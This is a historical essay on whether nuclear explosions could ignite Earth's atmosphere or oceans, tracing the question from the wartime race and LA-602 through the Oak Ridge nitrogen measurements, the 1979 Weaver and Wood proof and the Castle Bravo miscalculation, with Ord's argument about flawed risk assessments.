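Some argue from this that the whole race was a mistake. The scientists who pressed for a bomb did so because they feared Hitler would get one first. Without their pressure and labour there would have been no crash programme, and in peacetime it would have been much harder to justify spending 0.4 per cent of national income on one. On this view, their fear mainly brought nuclear weapons into the world early, perhaps by as much as a decade. If the bomb had arrived after Stalin's death in 1953, international control might have had a better chance. Ellsberg drew a parallel with the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when he and his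 colleagues planned feverishly against what they believed were hundreds of Soviet long-range missiles, of which American intelligence found four in 1961.

Walker, in *Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, supports the first step. He finds it difficult to imagine the United States investing so much in such a futuristic weapon without the German project and credible reports of it. The estimate of a decade is much less well supported. British physicists had already shown on paper that a bomb was practical, and Soviet spies were reading their conclusions in 1941. Someone would probably have built one within a few years of the war, though perhaps less hastily and without first using it on cities.

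Ord finds the same decision reasonable given what people could know at the time. Germany had an official project in 1939, before any other power had made a comparable commitment. By July 1940 its scientists had realised that plutonium could fuel a bomb, and by April 1942 they had a reactor experiment that produced more neutrons than it absorbed, about three months before Fermi did. The Deutsches Museum describes the German and American efforts as comparable until that summer. Germany's spending on the V-2 showed that it had the industrial capacity for a bomb. But Ord thinks a bomb project might have failed anyway because Germany lacked enough exceptional physicists, many of whom the Nazis had driven out.

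Both judgements can be right, because a reasonable bet can lose. The more interesting disagreement is over how long the bet stayed reasonable. After 1940, the Allies renewed the decision to race every time they committed more money, and they could have tried harder to learn whether they had an opponent. Ord is surprised that they spied so little on the German programme, given that fear of it had started their own.

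Rivals could learn something about each other's programmes without spies. Popp and colleagues point out that German journals published some 500 papers on nuclear physics and cosmic rays during the war, many by the people any bomb project would have needed. Peierls, whose memorandum had done much to start the race, read the journals for the first few years and found no sign of a crash programme. He called his findings "on the whole" reassuring. Soviet scientists drew the same conclusion from the fact that Heisenberg had found time to publish a book on cosmic rays. The Soviets had also guessed in 1940 that the Americans were working on a bomb, because well-known physicists had stopped publishing.

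Such evidence was only suggestive. In March 1944 Oppenheimer examined a new German paper on uranium, which Germany would have been foolish to publish if it had a serious project, and warned that the ignorance in it might be feigned. It would have been imprudent to call off the Manhattan Project because of a journal article. But a few well-placed agents in 1942 would have cost almost nothing compared with the project, and by the time better evidence came in 1944, the programme had so much momentum that Rotblat was the only one to leave.

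Better information about a rival's progress could have intensified the race. Ord thinks the Germans would very likely have expanded their own programme if they had known in 1942 how far the Americans had got. Ignorance could also lead to escalation. In 1943 some American scientists were so afraid that Germany might poison Allied food with radioactive waste that they began theoretical work on doing the same, and dropped it only when further analysis made the German threat look unlikely.

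### A danger that both sides share

The mistake about Germany also matters for atmospheric ignition, because how much American restraint could achieve depended on what others would do. If nature allows a fission bomb to ignite the air, it allows this to a German bomb as much as to an American one. Write h for the chance that nature allows it, a for the chance that America tests a bomb, and g for the chance that some rival does. If the two sides decide independently,

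P(catastrophe) = h × [1 − (1 − a)(1 − g)]

The term in brackets is the probability that at least one side tests. The h is outside the brackets because the two tests do not carry independent risks.

Suppose, for illustration, that h is 10 in a million and that an American programme has a 90 per cent chance of ending in a test.

| Chance that a rival tests | Risk if America continues | Risk if America stops | Reduction |
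|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 9.1 in a million | 1 in a million | 89 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 9.5 in a million | 5 in a million | 47 per cent |
| 90 per cent | 9.9 in a million | 9 in a million | 9 per cent |

Someone who believed in 1942 that Germany was close to a bomb would have concluded, as in the bottom row, that stopping was nearly useless. At least during the war, the true position was nearer the top row or above it. Overestimating the rival therefore made a bomb seem more necessary and refusing to explode one seem more futile.

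The same reasoning changes how much risk a government should accept. The break-even risk at Trinity was Δq × b, the reduction in the chance of defeat times how bad defeat would be compared with extinction. That formula assumed that holding back removes the danger. If a rival will test anyway with probability g, going ahead adds only h × (1 − g) to the risk, and the highest tolerable h becomes

h* = Δq × b / (1 − g)

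With g at 90 per cent, the threshold is ten times as high. Compton's three in a million would become thirty in a million, without any change in how much he valued mankind. As g approaches certainty, the formula permits any risk. This reasoning is sound for one side whose choice cannot affect the other. But if two rivals each expect the other to test and raise their thresholds accordingly, both may go ahead at a risk that neither would have accepted alone, and each could say that its own restraint would have made no difference.

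The way out is to lower g, which a secret halt does not do. According to the Deutsches Museum, Heisenberg won support for his research partly by arguing that the Americans were probably working on the same thing. An American halt might have weakened his case, but only if the Germans had known about it.

### What a warning would have given away

Even a bitter enemy had an interest in knowing about the danger, because it was shared. Hitler could not have won the war with a bomb that burned the atmosphere. Suppose Bethe's calculation had instead indicated that a test was as likely as not to ignite the atmosphere, and suppose Germany had an even chance of testing a bomb. If the Americans had stopped and said nothing, the chance of catastrophe would still have been 25 per cent. A warning with a four-in-five chance of persuading Germany to stop would have cut it to 5 per cent.

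The German government would have had good reason to distrust an enemy's warning that a certain weapon was too dangerous to build. But a recipient can check a calculation, unlike a promise. The relevant physics had been published, and Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, one of Heisenberg's closest collaborators, had worked before the war on the fusion reactions that power stars, as Bethe had. He was about as well qualified as anyone to judge the argument.

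The actual answer was reassuring, so sharing it would have had much less benefit than sharing an alarming one, but still some. If Bethe and Konopinski were right, the Germans would have gained only peace of mind from the calculation. If there was a mistake in it, a German physicist had as much reason to find it as an American, and no attachment to the American project.

But the letter itself would have given away secrets. Ord calls the feasibility of atomic weapons one of the most important secrets of the war, although it amounts to a single bit of information, because governments hesitated to spend a fortune on something that might not work. If the Germans had seen a calculation of whether a bomb would ignite the air, they could have inferred that serious people expected to have one. Popp and colleagues find no German work on fission by fast neutrons in uranium-235, the principle of the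 uranium bomb, and any account of how hot the explosion would get might have led the Germans to it. Heisenberg could have taken such a letter to Speer as proof that the Americans were ahead.

Warning Germany would have been justified if the danger had been 50 per cent. But Bethe thought it was nil, and in that case a review by the enemy would have reduced the risk by a tiny amount while making a Nazi bomb more likely. No sensible official would have agreed to it. But secrecy did not depend on this comparison, which nobody is known to have made, and the rules that kept the calculation from Berlin also kept it from neutral physicists and most of the project's own.

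### What the Soviets knew

There is little evidence that Soviet scientists considered atmospheric ignition, either on their own or because a spy told them about it, but they were certainly close to the question. Goncharov's *Beginnings of the Soviet H-Bomb Program* reports that on 22 September 1945 the physicist Yakov Frenkel wrote to Igor Kurchatov, the head of the Soviet bomb programme, suggesting that fission bombs might be used to fuse light nuclei. Fermi had suggested the same idea to Teller in 1941, and within a year Teller was asking whether a fission bomb could ignite the atmosphere.

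Soviet spies could also have passed the ignition question to Moscow. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team and the most valuable of these spies, was at Los Alamos from August 1944 until August 1946, the month Konopinski, Marvin and Teller completed LA-602. Ord's list of the major information the Soviets obtained includes plutonium, reactor design and implosion, but nothing on ignition. Fuchs did know the early ideas for the Super. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) quotes Bethe's view that a Soviet programme based on them "must have led to the same failure" as the American one, because nearly every important assumption was wrong. The ignition argument would have held up better, since it depends on how air gains and loses heat and hardly at all on how the bomb works.

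The Soviets could soon learn the American conclusion without a spy. In March 1946, Bethe discussed the danger openly in an article that mentions "much public discussion" of whether a bomb could start a reaction in the atmosphere. Anyone in Moscow could read that a leading American theorist thought a bomb would not ignite the air, although the full calculation stayed secret into the 1970s. By the time the Soviet Union tested its first fission bomb in August 1949, American bombs had exploded without igniting the atmosphere. This settled the question for fission bombs, but not necessarily for the thermonuclear bombs that Soviet physicists were by then trying to design.

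Their apparent silence is hard to interpret. They may never have asked the question, or someone may have asked it and got an answer as quickly as Teller did from Bethe. The American record would look nearly as empty without Compton's memoir, Buck's article and the decision to declassify LA-602.

### Bohr's proposal

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr came closest to attempting openness between the rivals. In 1944 he argued that the Western allies should bring the Soviet Union in as a partner before they used the bomb. He made the proposal because he feared an arms race after the war, not because of atmospheric ignition. He had also long believed that science should be open and stand above national quarrels.

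According to Ord, Bohr made his case to Roosevelt in a paper and won him over. Roosevelt then sent him to persuade Churchill, who rejected the idea out of hand because he opposed any concession, especially to the Soviets.

In hindsight, the plan would have done little harm, since Soviet agents were already sending home much of what it would have disclosed. Ord is unsure whether it could have prevented the Cold War, or whether it was a good idea given what Roosevelt and Churchill knew. Stalin might have accepted the offer and raced anyway. But a limited version would have been enough to deal with the ignition question. The Soviet Union was an ally, had capable theorists, and stood to lose as much as anyone if the calculation was wrong. A partnership agreed in 1944 would have given Soviet physicists perhaps a year to check the ignition argument before Trinity. By then, the main objection to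 showing it to Germany had also weakened.

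## From Bikini to the hydrogen bomb: later doubts and checks, 1946 to 1979

In July 1946 the US Navy exploded two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific to test their effects on a fleet of unwanted warships. The first bomb of Operation Crossroads went off in the air on 1 July. The second, Baker, went off on 25 July under about 27 metres of water and was the first underwater nuclear explosion. The US government had announced the tests months ahead, so for the first time people outside the project could object before a bomb exploded.

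In 1946, Percy Bridgman, a Harvard physicist who won the Nobel Prize later that year for his work on matter under high pressure, worried that an underwater bomb might start fusion in the sea. In a letter that Wellerstein quotes on the Nuclear Secrecy Blog, he admitted that he knew little about nuclear physics and attacked the reasoning instead. Even the best mind, he wrote, cannot imagine everything that might happen "when we push far into new territory". He thought that any case for running "even the slightest risk of such a colossal catastrophe" would look "exceedingly weak" to people outside the field.

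Wellerstein doubts that Bridgman really expected the world to end. Bridgman was more afraid that the public would later learn that scientists had relied on flimsy evidence. He warned that people might then turn against science, which could lead to "suppression of all scientific freedom". This backlash could only happen if the sea did not ignite. He seems to have been too pessimistic about the public's reaction. When Buck told newspaper readers in 1959 that physicists had accepted a small chance of destroying the Earth, hardly anyone complained.

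Bridgman sent the letter to Bethe. Norris Bradbury, who had succeeded Oppenheimer as director of Los Alamos, forwarded it to Groves by teleprinter on 13 March 1946. Wellerstein could not tell whether the letter changed anything.

Two days later the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* published Bethe's article "Can Air or Water Be Exploded?" Bethe may have been replying to Bridgman, if Bridgman had written some weeks earlier, or to the wider public discussion he mentions in the article. He gave his reasons in public before the test, which nobody had done before Trinity.

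Bethe and Bridgman disagreed about what counted as new territory. Bethe argued that physicists had already studied faster collisions than any in a bomb. Bridgman's point about imagination did not depend on the kind of collision. Taken strictly, it would rule out every large experiment, because no one can list effects that no one has thought of. It works better as a demand that somebody say how much risk is acceptable and why, which nobody is known to have done in 1946.

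The acceptable risk should have been lower than in wartime. No enemy was about to win a war, and no other country had a bomb, so American restraint would have removed the danger for at least a few years. If the underwater test taught the Navy enough to save 1,000 sailors in some later war, the break-even chance of igniting the sea was about 1 in 2.3 million, given the 2.3 billion people then alive. If extinction also prevented 1,000 future lives for each person alive, the break-even chance was about 1 in 2.3 billion. Even the higher figure is about one-seventh of the three in a million that Buck attributed to Compton.

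### Why water was a harder case than air

Sea water is roughly 800 times as dense as air. This makes no difference to the balance between heating and cooling, because packing nuclei and electrons more tightly speeds up fusion and radiation in the same proportion. But it makes a great difference to the size of fire that a bomb would have to start. The fast particles that keep the reaction hot would stop 800 times sooner, so the 57-metre sphere in LA-602 would shrink to a radius of about 7 centimetres. Its volume would fall by a factor of 800³ while its density rose by 800, so the energy needed to heat it would fall by a factor of

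800³ / 800 = 640,000

Trinity fell short of heating enough air by a factor of about a hundred million. In a fluid with the composition of air and the density of water, the same bomb would have fallen short by a factor of only about 200.

The safety of the oceans therefore depended mostly on what water is made of. Hydrogen can fuse with oxygen, but Wiescher points out that this reaction releases little energy and has an extremely low cross section. It yields about 0.6 MeV, compared with 17.7 MeV for the nitrogen reaction in LA-602. Two oxygen nuclei must overcome an even higher barrier to fuse than two nitrogen nuclei. Two ordinary hydrogen nuclei can fuse only if one turns into a neutron as they meet, which is so rare that the Sun's hydrogen lasts for billions of years. Deuterium fuses much more easily, but only about one in 6,000 hydrogen nuclei in the sea is deuterium.

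Physicists knew all this in 1946, so Bethe had good reason to be confident. But the sea is safe only because it contains so little deuterium, and until 1979 no one had published how much would make ignition possible.

Vice Admiral William Blandy, who commanded the tests, reassured the public without explaining the physics. In a speech that Wiescher quotes, he promised that the bomb would not turn the sea to gas and drop every ship to the bottom, would not blow a hole in the sea bed and let the water drain out, and would "not destroy gravity". His conclusion was right, and his audience had heard some very strange rumours. But by listing a question that a leading physicist had asked seriously alongside the end of gravity, he made it sound like one that only a crank would ask.

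The Baker test did not ignite the sea, but it drenched the target ships in radioactive water. The deeper test planned to follow it never took place.

Wellerstein speculates that Bridgman's letter may have prompted Konopinski, Marvin and Teller to write LA-602, because the timing roughly fits. The report is dated 14 August 1946, five months after the letter reached Groves but 20 days after Baker, the test Bridgman was worried about. It also deals with the air, and considers water only as steam over a heated ocean. Even without the letter, Teller's plans for the Super were reason enough to write it.

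### The measurement at Oak Ridge

President Truman announced on 31 January 1950 that the United States would develop the hydrogen bomb. Its designers hoped to reach temperatures much closer to those at which LA-602 had found the smallest margin, and the result at those temperatures depended on a cross section that nobody had measured. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that had taken over the bomb programme, approved a cyclotron at Oak Ridge to study fusion reactions. A cyclotron uses a magnet to keep charged particles moving in a widening spiral as they gain enough speed to be fired at a target.

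Alexander Zucker, who arrived in August 1950 as a new PhD, did much of the work. According to the history pages of Y-12, the plant that had separated uranium for the Hiroshima bomb, his managers asked him that autumn for a source of nitrogen atoms with three electrons removed. He and his colleague Royce Jones had one working by November. Building a 63-inch cyclotron around it, inside one of the huge magnets left over from the wartime uranium work, took about nine months from the spring of 1951. Zucker and Harry Reynolds then measured the nitrogen reaction and, by Y-12's account, found it too small to make atmospheric ignition a credible threat.

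Y-12's history also says Zucker was asked from the start whether a hydrogen bomb could ignite the air. But Wiescher and Langanke report Zucker's remark that, for security reasons, nobody directly told him or the other experimenters why the data were wanted. Both accounts seem to come from Zucker. Wiescher and Langanke's is more specific, and a history written decades later could easily have confused the experiment's purpose with what he was told at the time. He may also have guessed the purpose.

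Keeping the staff uninformed had one advantage, since they could not favour the wanted answer without knowing what it was. But it also meant they could not judge which measurement mattered most.

In *Nuclear Reactions with Energetic Nitrogen Ions* (1953), Reynolds, Scott and Zucker report firing nitrogen ions at a series of targets for up to half an hour each, then removing each target through an air lock and measuring its radioactivity with a Geiger counter. The beam reached 30 MeV. When a nitrogen nucleus hits another at rest, half of its energy carries the pair forward, which leaves at most 15 MeV for the collision. That is well above the 8.5 MeV barrier and equals the average collision energy in air at a temperature of 10 MeV, so the experiment covered the relevant energies.

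The nitrogen results were rough. The team had no nitrogen target free of other light elements, and the tantalum nitride they used contained some carbon and oxygen. They reported yields only relative to a reaction in carbon, not as absolute cross sections. The experiment also could not have detected the reaction that LA-602 treated as the most dangerous, because that reaction produces magnesium-24 and helium, which are both stable, and a Geiger counter detects only radioactive products.

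Better evidence came in Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Electronuclear Research Division Semiannual Progress Report for Period Ending March 20, 1955* (1955), which describes gas-target measurements of how nitrogen nuclei bounce off each other. It also compares reactions started by nitrogen with reactions started by protons that form the same combined nucleus. Where only light particles came out, the cross sections were similar in size, so nitrogen was behaving much like other nuclei. Unexpectedly, reactions that ended in two fragments of roughly equal mass were at least a hundred times more common with nitrogen than with protons. One of these, in which a nitrogen nucleus passes a neutron to another, releases only about 0.3 MeV, too little to keep the atmosphere burning.

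In March 1955 the laboratory was still planning a magnet to identify stable products. Unless there were unpublished classified results, Y-12's account that a single experiment settled the question is oversimplified.

### Half the assumed cross section

Wiescher has described the result in two ways that seem to conflict. In one account, Zucker "confirmed" Teller's estimates of the nitrogen reaction, and Wiescher also calls the result a confirmation in his lecture slides, *Historical developments and moments in Nuclear Astrophysics*. (The slides name the 86-inch cyclotron, but that machine accelerated protons, and the nitrogen work used the 63-inch one.) But in his article with Langanke, the measurements show a smaller fusion probability than Teller and his colleagues had assumed.

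Wiescher described the same result once as a test of the safety argument and once as a test of the 2-barn figure in LA-602. Both descriptions are true if the figure was an upper limit, and he himself calls it a crude estimate that was probably a reliable upper limit. A measurement below that limit confirms it and also shows that the true value is lower.

Neither account gives the measured value in barns, but simple mechanics shows roughly where it should lie. LA-602 allowed the full 2 barns for every collision above the barrier. In fact, two nuclei on course for a glancing blow push each other aside and miss. Allowing for this gives

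σ(E) ≈ 2 barns × (1 − B/E)

where B is the barrier of 8.5 MeV and E is the collision energy. At 15 MeV this comes to about 0.9 barns, less than half the assumed figure. Averaged over all the collisions in air at 10 MeV, the correction nearly halves the energy gained and raises the safety factor from about 1.6 to about 3.

Later work supports the lower value. In 1982 DeYoung and colleagues measured the nitrogen reaction again at collision energies from 7 to 25 MeV, this time using the gamma rays from eleven product nuclei. The fusion cross section levelled off at a lower value than they had expected from earlier results on similar nuclei. The cross section also varied smoothly with energy, fluctuating by only 1 or 2 per cent. Nitrogen therefore had nothing in that range like the energy level that makes deuterium and tritium react so readily.

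### What the big explosions could show

By then the largest bombs had already been tested. On 1 November 1952 the Atomic Energy Commission carried out the first full hydrogen bomb test, called Mike, on a small Pacific island. According to American Heritage's *The Detonation of the First Hydrogen Bomb*, the fireball was three miles across and left a crater in the ocean floor where the island had been. In a passage that a reader posted on the Nuclear Secrecy Blog, Harold Agnew, a physicist who watched from at least 20 miles away, remembered that "the heat just kept coming", whereas a smaller bomb gave only a brief flash.

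It is unclear whether anyone at the Mike test had the Oak Ridge result. The cyclotron started running in 1952 and its first paper came out in 1953, so the physicists may have had the result some months before the test or only after it. Nobody is known to have delayed the test to wait for it.

Historians disagree about how much the possibility of ignition worried scientists. Wiescher and Langanke say that the fear lasted throughout the test programme, while Wellerstein finds little evidence that it troubled the scientists much after Crossroads. The cyclotron supports Wiescher and Langanke, since somebody thought the question justified a new machine. But the machine had other uses, including the study of deuterium and tritium reactions for the bomb itself. The nitrogen problem was also given to a man just out of university, so probably a few people wanted to settle a remaining question and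 were not alarmed.

Wellerstein also points out that bomb designers spent years trying to make deuterium burn and found it very hard, even though they could ignite it with a fission bomb and arrange it however they chose. Air is a far worse fuel, and nobody had arranged it to burn. This is a strong argument that the nitrogen in air would not ignite, and it doesn't require a measured cross section. Bethe could not have used it in 1942, because nobody had yet tried to make deuterium burn.

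The biggest nuclear explosion was the Soviet test of October 1961 over Novaya Zemlya, in the Arctic, which released about 50 megatons. According to Wiescher and Langanke, the test showed experimentally that the conditions for ignition had not been reached. It could hardly show more, because heating LA-602's 57-metre sphere of air to 10 MeV would take about 29,000 megatons, nearly 600 times the bomb's yield, and a bigger yield mostly heats more air without making it hotter. When Advanced Science News' *Could a nuclear explosion set Earth's atmosphere on fire?* (2024) asked whether a powerful enough bomb could ever be built, Wiescher replied that "the limits were luckily never tested", though he thought the air too thin to burn.

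The tests did change the atmosphere all over the world, through a reaction that LA-602 had left out. Neutrons from the bombs turned some of the nitrogen in the air into radioactive carbon-14, and by the 1960s its proportion in the air had doubled. The reaction gives off too little energy to ignite anything, so the omission did not affect the report's conclusion. But it supports Bridgman's point that people do not think of everything, because Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had set out to consider what a bomb might do to nitrogen and missed an effect that a chemist could later measure in every living thing.

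### What it would take to burn an ocean

In 1975, Dudley asked for somebody to repeat the ignition calculations on a modern computer. Wellerstein thinks this led to *Necessary conditions for the initiation and propagation of nuclear-detonation waves in plane atmospheres* (Weaver and Wood, 1979). Weaver and Wood were insiders who worked at Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, and Lowell Wood was a protégé of Teller. But they published in a physics journal that anyone could read, 34 years after Trinity.

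Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had shown that one simple kind of nuclear burning dies out, but had admitted that a more complicated kind might not. Weaver and Wood instead worked out conditions that any nuclear detonation must meet to travel without limit through a layer of gas or liquid. If the air or the sea fails one of those conditions, a detonation cannot spread through it without limit, however the burning proceeds. They assumed a flat layer and a flat front, which seems cautious because a flat front loses no energy sideways.

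"Necessary conditions for the initiation and propagation of nuclear-detonation waves in plane atmospheres" (1979) considers two kinds of detonation. In one, the radiation is trapped, so matter and radiation reach similar temperatures. In the other, the radiation escapes and the matter stays much hotter than the radiation. The paper also allows for fast particles from one fusion causing another before they slow down. It concludes that neither the atmosphere nor the oceans can sustain a spreading nuclear detonation "under any circumstances".

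A rough energy calculation shows why the size of the bomb makes no difference to whether the sea ignites when the radiation is trapped. Each deuterium nucleus releases about 7 MeV if it burns completely. Since there is one for every 6,000 hydrogen nuclei, this gives about 2,400 electron-volts per water molecule, spread among its three nuclei and ten electrons. The water would reach little more than a million kelvin, about a tenth of the temperature at the centre of the Sun. Deuterium burns far too slowly at that temperature to heat the next layer. A larger bomb would boil more of the sea, but the burning would still stop once it depended on energy from the deuterium alone.

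Wellerstein reports that Weaver and Wood also calculated what it would take for an ocean to ignite. An explosion of 20 million megatons could ignite one with 20 times as much deuterium as the real ocean, or one nucleus in 300. By the same rough estimate, the burning water would reach about 18 million kelvin, slightly hotter than the centre of the Sun.

They called that amount of energy "fantastic". It is 400,000 times the yield of the 1961 Soviet bomb. (Wellerstein compares it with that bomb's full design yield, but his figure is ten times too high.) At about 85,000 tons of TNT per kilogram, such a bomb would need some 235,000 tonnes of deuterium. The impact that killed the dinosaurs released more energy, about 120 million megatons by Wellerstein's figures. But it is little evidence about ignition, because an asteroid spreads its energy through an enormous mass of rock and water and heats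 it far less than a bomb would.

Bethe's "simply impossible" is therefore true of Earth but not of every possible ocean, because the answer depends on the water's deuterium concentration, which chemists can measure. A twentyfold difference between planets is plausible, since deuterium is more than a hundred times as common in the little water Venus has left as it is in water on Earth. Teller's question was reasonable, even though the answer for Earth was no.

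A factor of 20 is far smaller than the factor of a hundred million by which Trinity fell short, but it is in some ways the better margin because no bomb designer can use it up.

### Tests first, proof last

Each large step came before some of the evidence that would have justified it.

| Explosion | Evidence in hand | Evidence still to come |
|---|---|---|
| Trinity, July 1945 | Secret calculations with an assumed cross section | Any public argument or measurement of the nitrogen reaction |
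| Baker, July 1946 | Four explosions in air and Bethe's article | LA-602, 20 days later |
| Mike, November 1952 | LA-602 and possibly the first Oak Ridge results | Published nitrogen data, 1953 |
| Soviet 50-megaton test, October 1961 | Published nitrogen data | General proof, 1979 |

This order does not make the tests reckless. Later work kept finding that the physicists had erred on the safe side, as they had meant to. Wiescher told Advanced Science News that people in the early test programme did not know how reliable their models were, and that in hindsight the models were "pretty good". But if the nitrogen cross section had turned out to be 4 barns, the safety factor at 10 MeV would have fallen below 1, and the physicists would have learned this after they had started exploding bombs. A fission bomb would still have been far too cool and too small to ignite the air, but the argument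 that the Super was safe would have been much weaker.

A reader of the Nuclear Secrecy Blog argues that the Earth's survival after nuclear tests is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because if a test had ignited the air, nobody would be left to look back on it. The cyclotron measurements don't have this problem, since they could have given an alarming result without harming anyone.

Zucker and his colleagues also built the nitrogen machine quickly, in about fifteen months from the first request for an ion source to a working cyclotron. Nearly three years passed between the Berkeley meeting and Trinity, but in wartime the magnet would have had to come from the plant that was separating uranium for the Hiroshima bomb. Groves would surely have refused to give it up for a danger that his best theorists had dismissed. After August 1945 he no longer had that reason to refuse. Konopinski,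 Marvin and Teller called for a better measurement a year later, but nobody is known to have started work on one until 1950.

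## Castle Bravo: a bomb calculation that was wrong

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb on a reef at Bikini Atoll, in a test called Castle Bravo. It released 15 megatons, about a thousand times the energy of the Hiroshima bomb and at least twice what its designers at Los Alamos had expected. It remains the largest American nuclear test. The laboratory, which had judged in 1945 that a bomb would not ignite the atmosphere, knew far more about fusion by 1954 but still badly miscalculated a thermonuclear explosion.

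Sources differ slightly on the expected yield. Ord puts it at 5 megatons, Brookings' *Castle Bravo* at 5 to 6, the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014) at 6, and Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* at 6 to 7. These could all be versions of one estimate. The more important disagreement is over the highest yield anyone thought possible. The Nuclear Weapon Archive gives a range of 4 to 8 megatons, which would make the actual yield of 15 megatons nearly double the supposed maximum. But Kunkle and Ristvet (2013), in *Castle Bravo*, a history published by the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, write that 15 megatons was "not a total surprise". The test's scientific staff had asked Los Alamos for an upper limit, and on 18 February the designers sent one that was "not expected but should be allowed for in safety considerations". William Ogle,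 who led the scientific group at the test, had already positioned the aircraft using his own upper limit of more than 15 megatons.

Kunkle worked at Los Alamos and Ristvet at the agency, so neither was an independent historian, but they cite a dated message. Both accounts could be right if 4 to 8 megatons was the likely range and the upper limit was a separate figure for safety.

### Who was harmed, and why

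Ogle's caution may have saved the aircrews, but it didn't protect the people living nearby. Within hours, radioactive debris fell on the atolls of Rongelap, Rongerik and Utirik. The Americans evacuated 236 islanders and 28 of their own servicemen, though according to the National Security Archive, the people of Rongelap and Utirik waited two days. Kunkle and Ristvet count about 665 overexposed islanders, so most of them evidently weren't evacuated. The fallout also contaminated 23 Japanese fishermen on the Lucky Dragon, a boat 14 miles outside the official danger area. One of them, Aikichi Kuboyama, died that September of a liver illness that the radiation may have made worse, and the US government sent his widow $2,800.

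The unexpected yield made the fallout worse but did not cause it. Kunkle and Ristvet argue that a bomb of the expected size would also have contaminated the inhabited atolls, because its cloud would have been nearly as high and wide. They also reject Atomic Energy Commission chairman Lewis Strauss's explanation to the press that the wind had shifted. The important high-altitude winds were only about 10 degrees off the forecast.

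The safety argument was mistaken because it considered winds at the wrong height. At a midnight briefing before the test, the planners expected nearly calm air at 10,000 feet, but assumed a 10-knot wind blowing towards the islands as "the most pessimistic situation that could occur". They calculated that fallout would still take 12 to 15 hours to travel as far as Rongelap, and concluded that none should reach it. But the fallout on Rongelap came from the top of the cloud, far above 10,000 feet.

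### The lithium story

Most accounts attribute the unexpected yield to lithium. The bomb's fuel was lithium deuteride, a solid compound of lithium and deuterium. When a neutron hits lithium-6, the nucleus splits into helium and tritium, which then fuses with deuterium. The designers supposedly assumed that lithium-7, which made up about 60 per cent of the lithium, would contribute nothing. But a fast neutron can also split lithium-7 into helium and tritium, releasing a slower neutron that can then split lithium-6. Ord repeats this explanation and adds that lithium-7 contributed more energy than lithium-6.

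*Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project* (Bates and Chadwick, 2024) calls the lithium-7 explanation false. Modern computer codes at Los Alamos, where Bates and Chadwick work, show that lithium-7 added little to Bravo's yield. The result surprised them, so they asked the rival laboratory at Livermore for an independent check, and Peter Rambo got similar results there.

The story was easy to believe because physicists had underestimated a reaction in the fuel just when a bomb exceeded its predicted yield, and the obvious inference was that one had caused the other. On the day of the test, a journal published one of the first papers on the production of tritium from lithium-7 by fast neutrons. It gave a cross section of 0.05 barns for one of the ways this can happen. By July, Los Alamos had an estimate of 0.325 barns for the whole process, close to the modern value.

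Bates and Chadwick suggest that the real cause may have been errors in the equations of state, which describe how a material's pressure depends on its density and temperature, but they think the full reason may never be known. Their calculations are in an internal report, so outsiders have to rely on the word of two weapons laboratories, compared with one at most in 1945.

The correction weakens the parallel with atmospheric ignition. In the lithium story, physicists overlooked a nuclear reaction, the kind of mistake that could have undermined LA-602. If the equations of state were to blame, the comparison is much looser, because air at 10 MeV is a thin gas of free nuclei and electrons, and calculating its pressure doesn't require knowing how compressed metal behaves. But the wrong explanation circulated for decades, including in the laboratory's own documents, so competent people can evidently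 leave a plausible mistake unchecked for that long.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, use Bravo to illustrate a general problem with very small probabilities. A safety report that puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion really gives the chance of disaster if its argument is sound. Write X for the disaster and A for the argument being sound. The full probability is then

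P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The first term is the report's estimate multiplied by the chance that the argument is sound. The second is the chance that the argument is flawed multiplied by the chance of disaster in that case.

Suppose a report puts a risk at one in a trillion, and there is a 1 per cent chance that its argument contains a serious flaw. Suppose also that if it does, the chance of disaster is one in a thousand. Then

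P(X) = (10⁻¹² × 0.99) + (10⁻³ × 0.01) ≈ 10⁻⁵

The risk is one in 100,000, ten million times the stated figure. Almost all of it comes from the second term, so a better calculation that lowered the stated risk to one in a quadrillion would make no practical difference, while halving the chance of a flaw would halve the risk. For the second term to be as small as the first, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be one in ten billion. Few people could justify that figure after assuming that their reasoning had failed.

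Bethe's verdict that ignition was "simply impossible" sets the first term to zero and leaves the second as it was.

Ord and colleagues found no reliable statistics on how often risk assessments are flawed, so they looked at error rates in other fields. One analysis estimated that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in the best journals. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1 to 2 per cent of the time, even though patients' lives can depend on the right dose. Neither case is much like a calculation that Bethe and Teller had both worked on, but these rates make it hard to believe that a long theoretical argument has less than a one in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw.

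Ord and colleagues also distinguish errors of theory, model and calculation. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old was an error of theory, because nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats the planet from inside. They class Bravo as an error of model, based on the lithium story. The model was also the weakest part of LA-602. The theories of tunnelling and radiation were well tested and anyone with clearance could repeat the arithmetic, but Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had to choose which reactions to consider and what shape to assume for the fire.

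In general, a flaw in a calculation could just as easily mean that the true risk is lower than stated, but a stated risk of one in a trillion can rise far more than it can fall. Another objection is that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that holding on to the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel. This reply doesn't work for the bomb, because Teller had proposed a specific way that exploding one might ignite the air, and nobody had proposed a way that not exploding one might.

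### What Bravo says about 1945

Ord applies this to the wartime calculation. He argues that people should demand less than a 1 per cent chance of a major calculation error before a test that might end the world. Yet the American scientists made a major error at Bravo, on a problem they had studied for much longer and understood better. Ord is therefore "not too sure" that they successfully managed the risk Teller had noticed.

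An error rate is hard to estimate from one famous mistake, because people rarely write about predictions that came true. Suppose the bomb physicists made ten comparable calculations. If each had a 1 per cent chance of a major error, the chance of at least one would be about 10 per cent, and if each had a 10 per cent chance, it would be about 65 per cent. A failure like Bravo is therefore about seven times as likely at the higher rate. This is a good reason to doubt anyone who claimed to be 99 per cent reliable, though it doesn't show that the ignition calculation was wrong.

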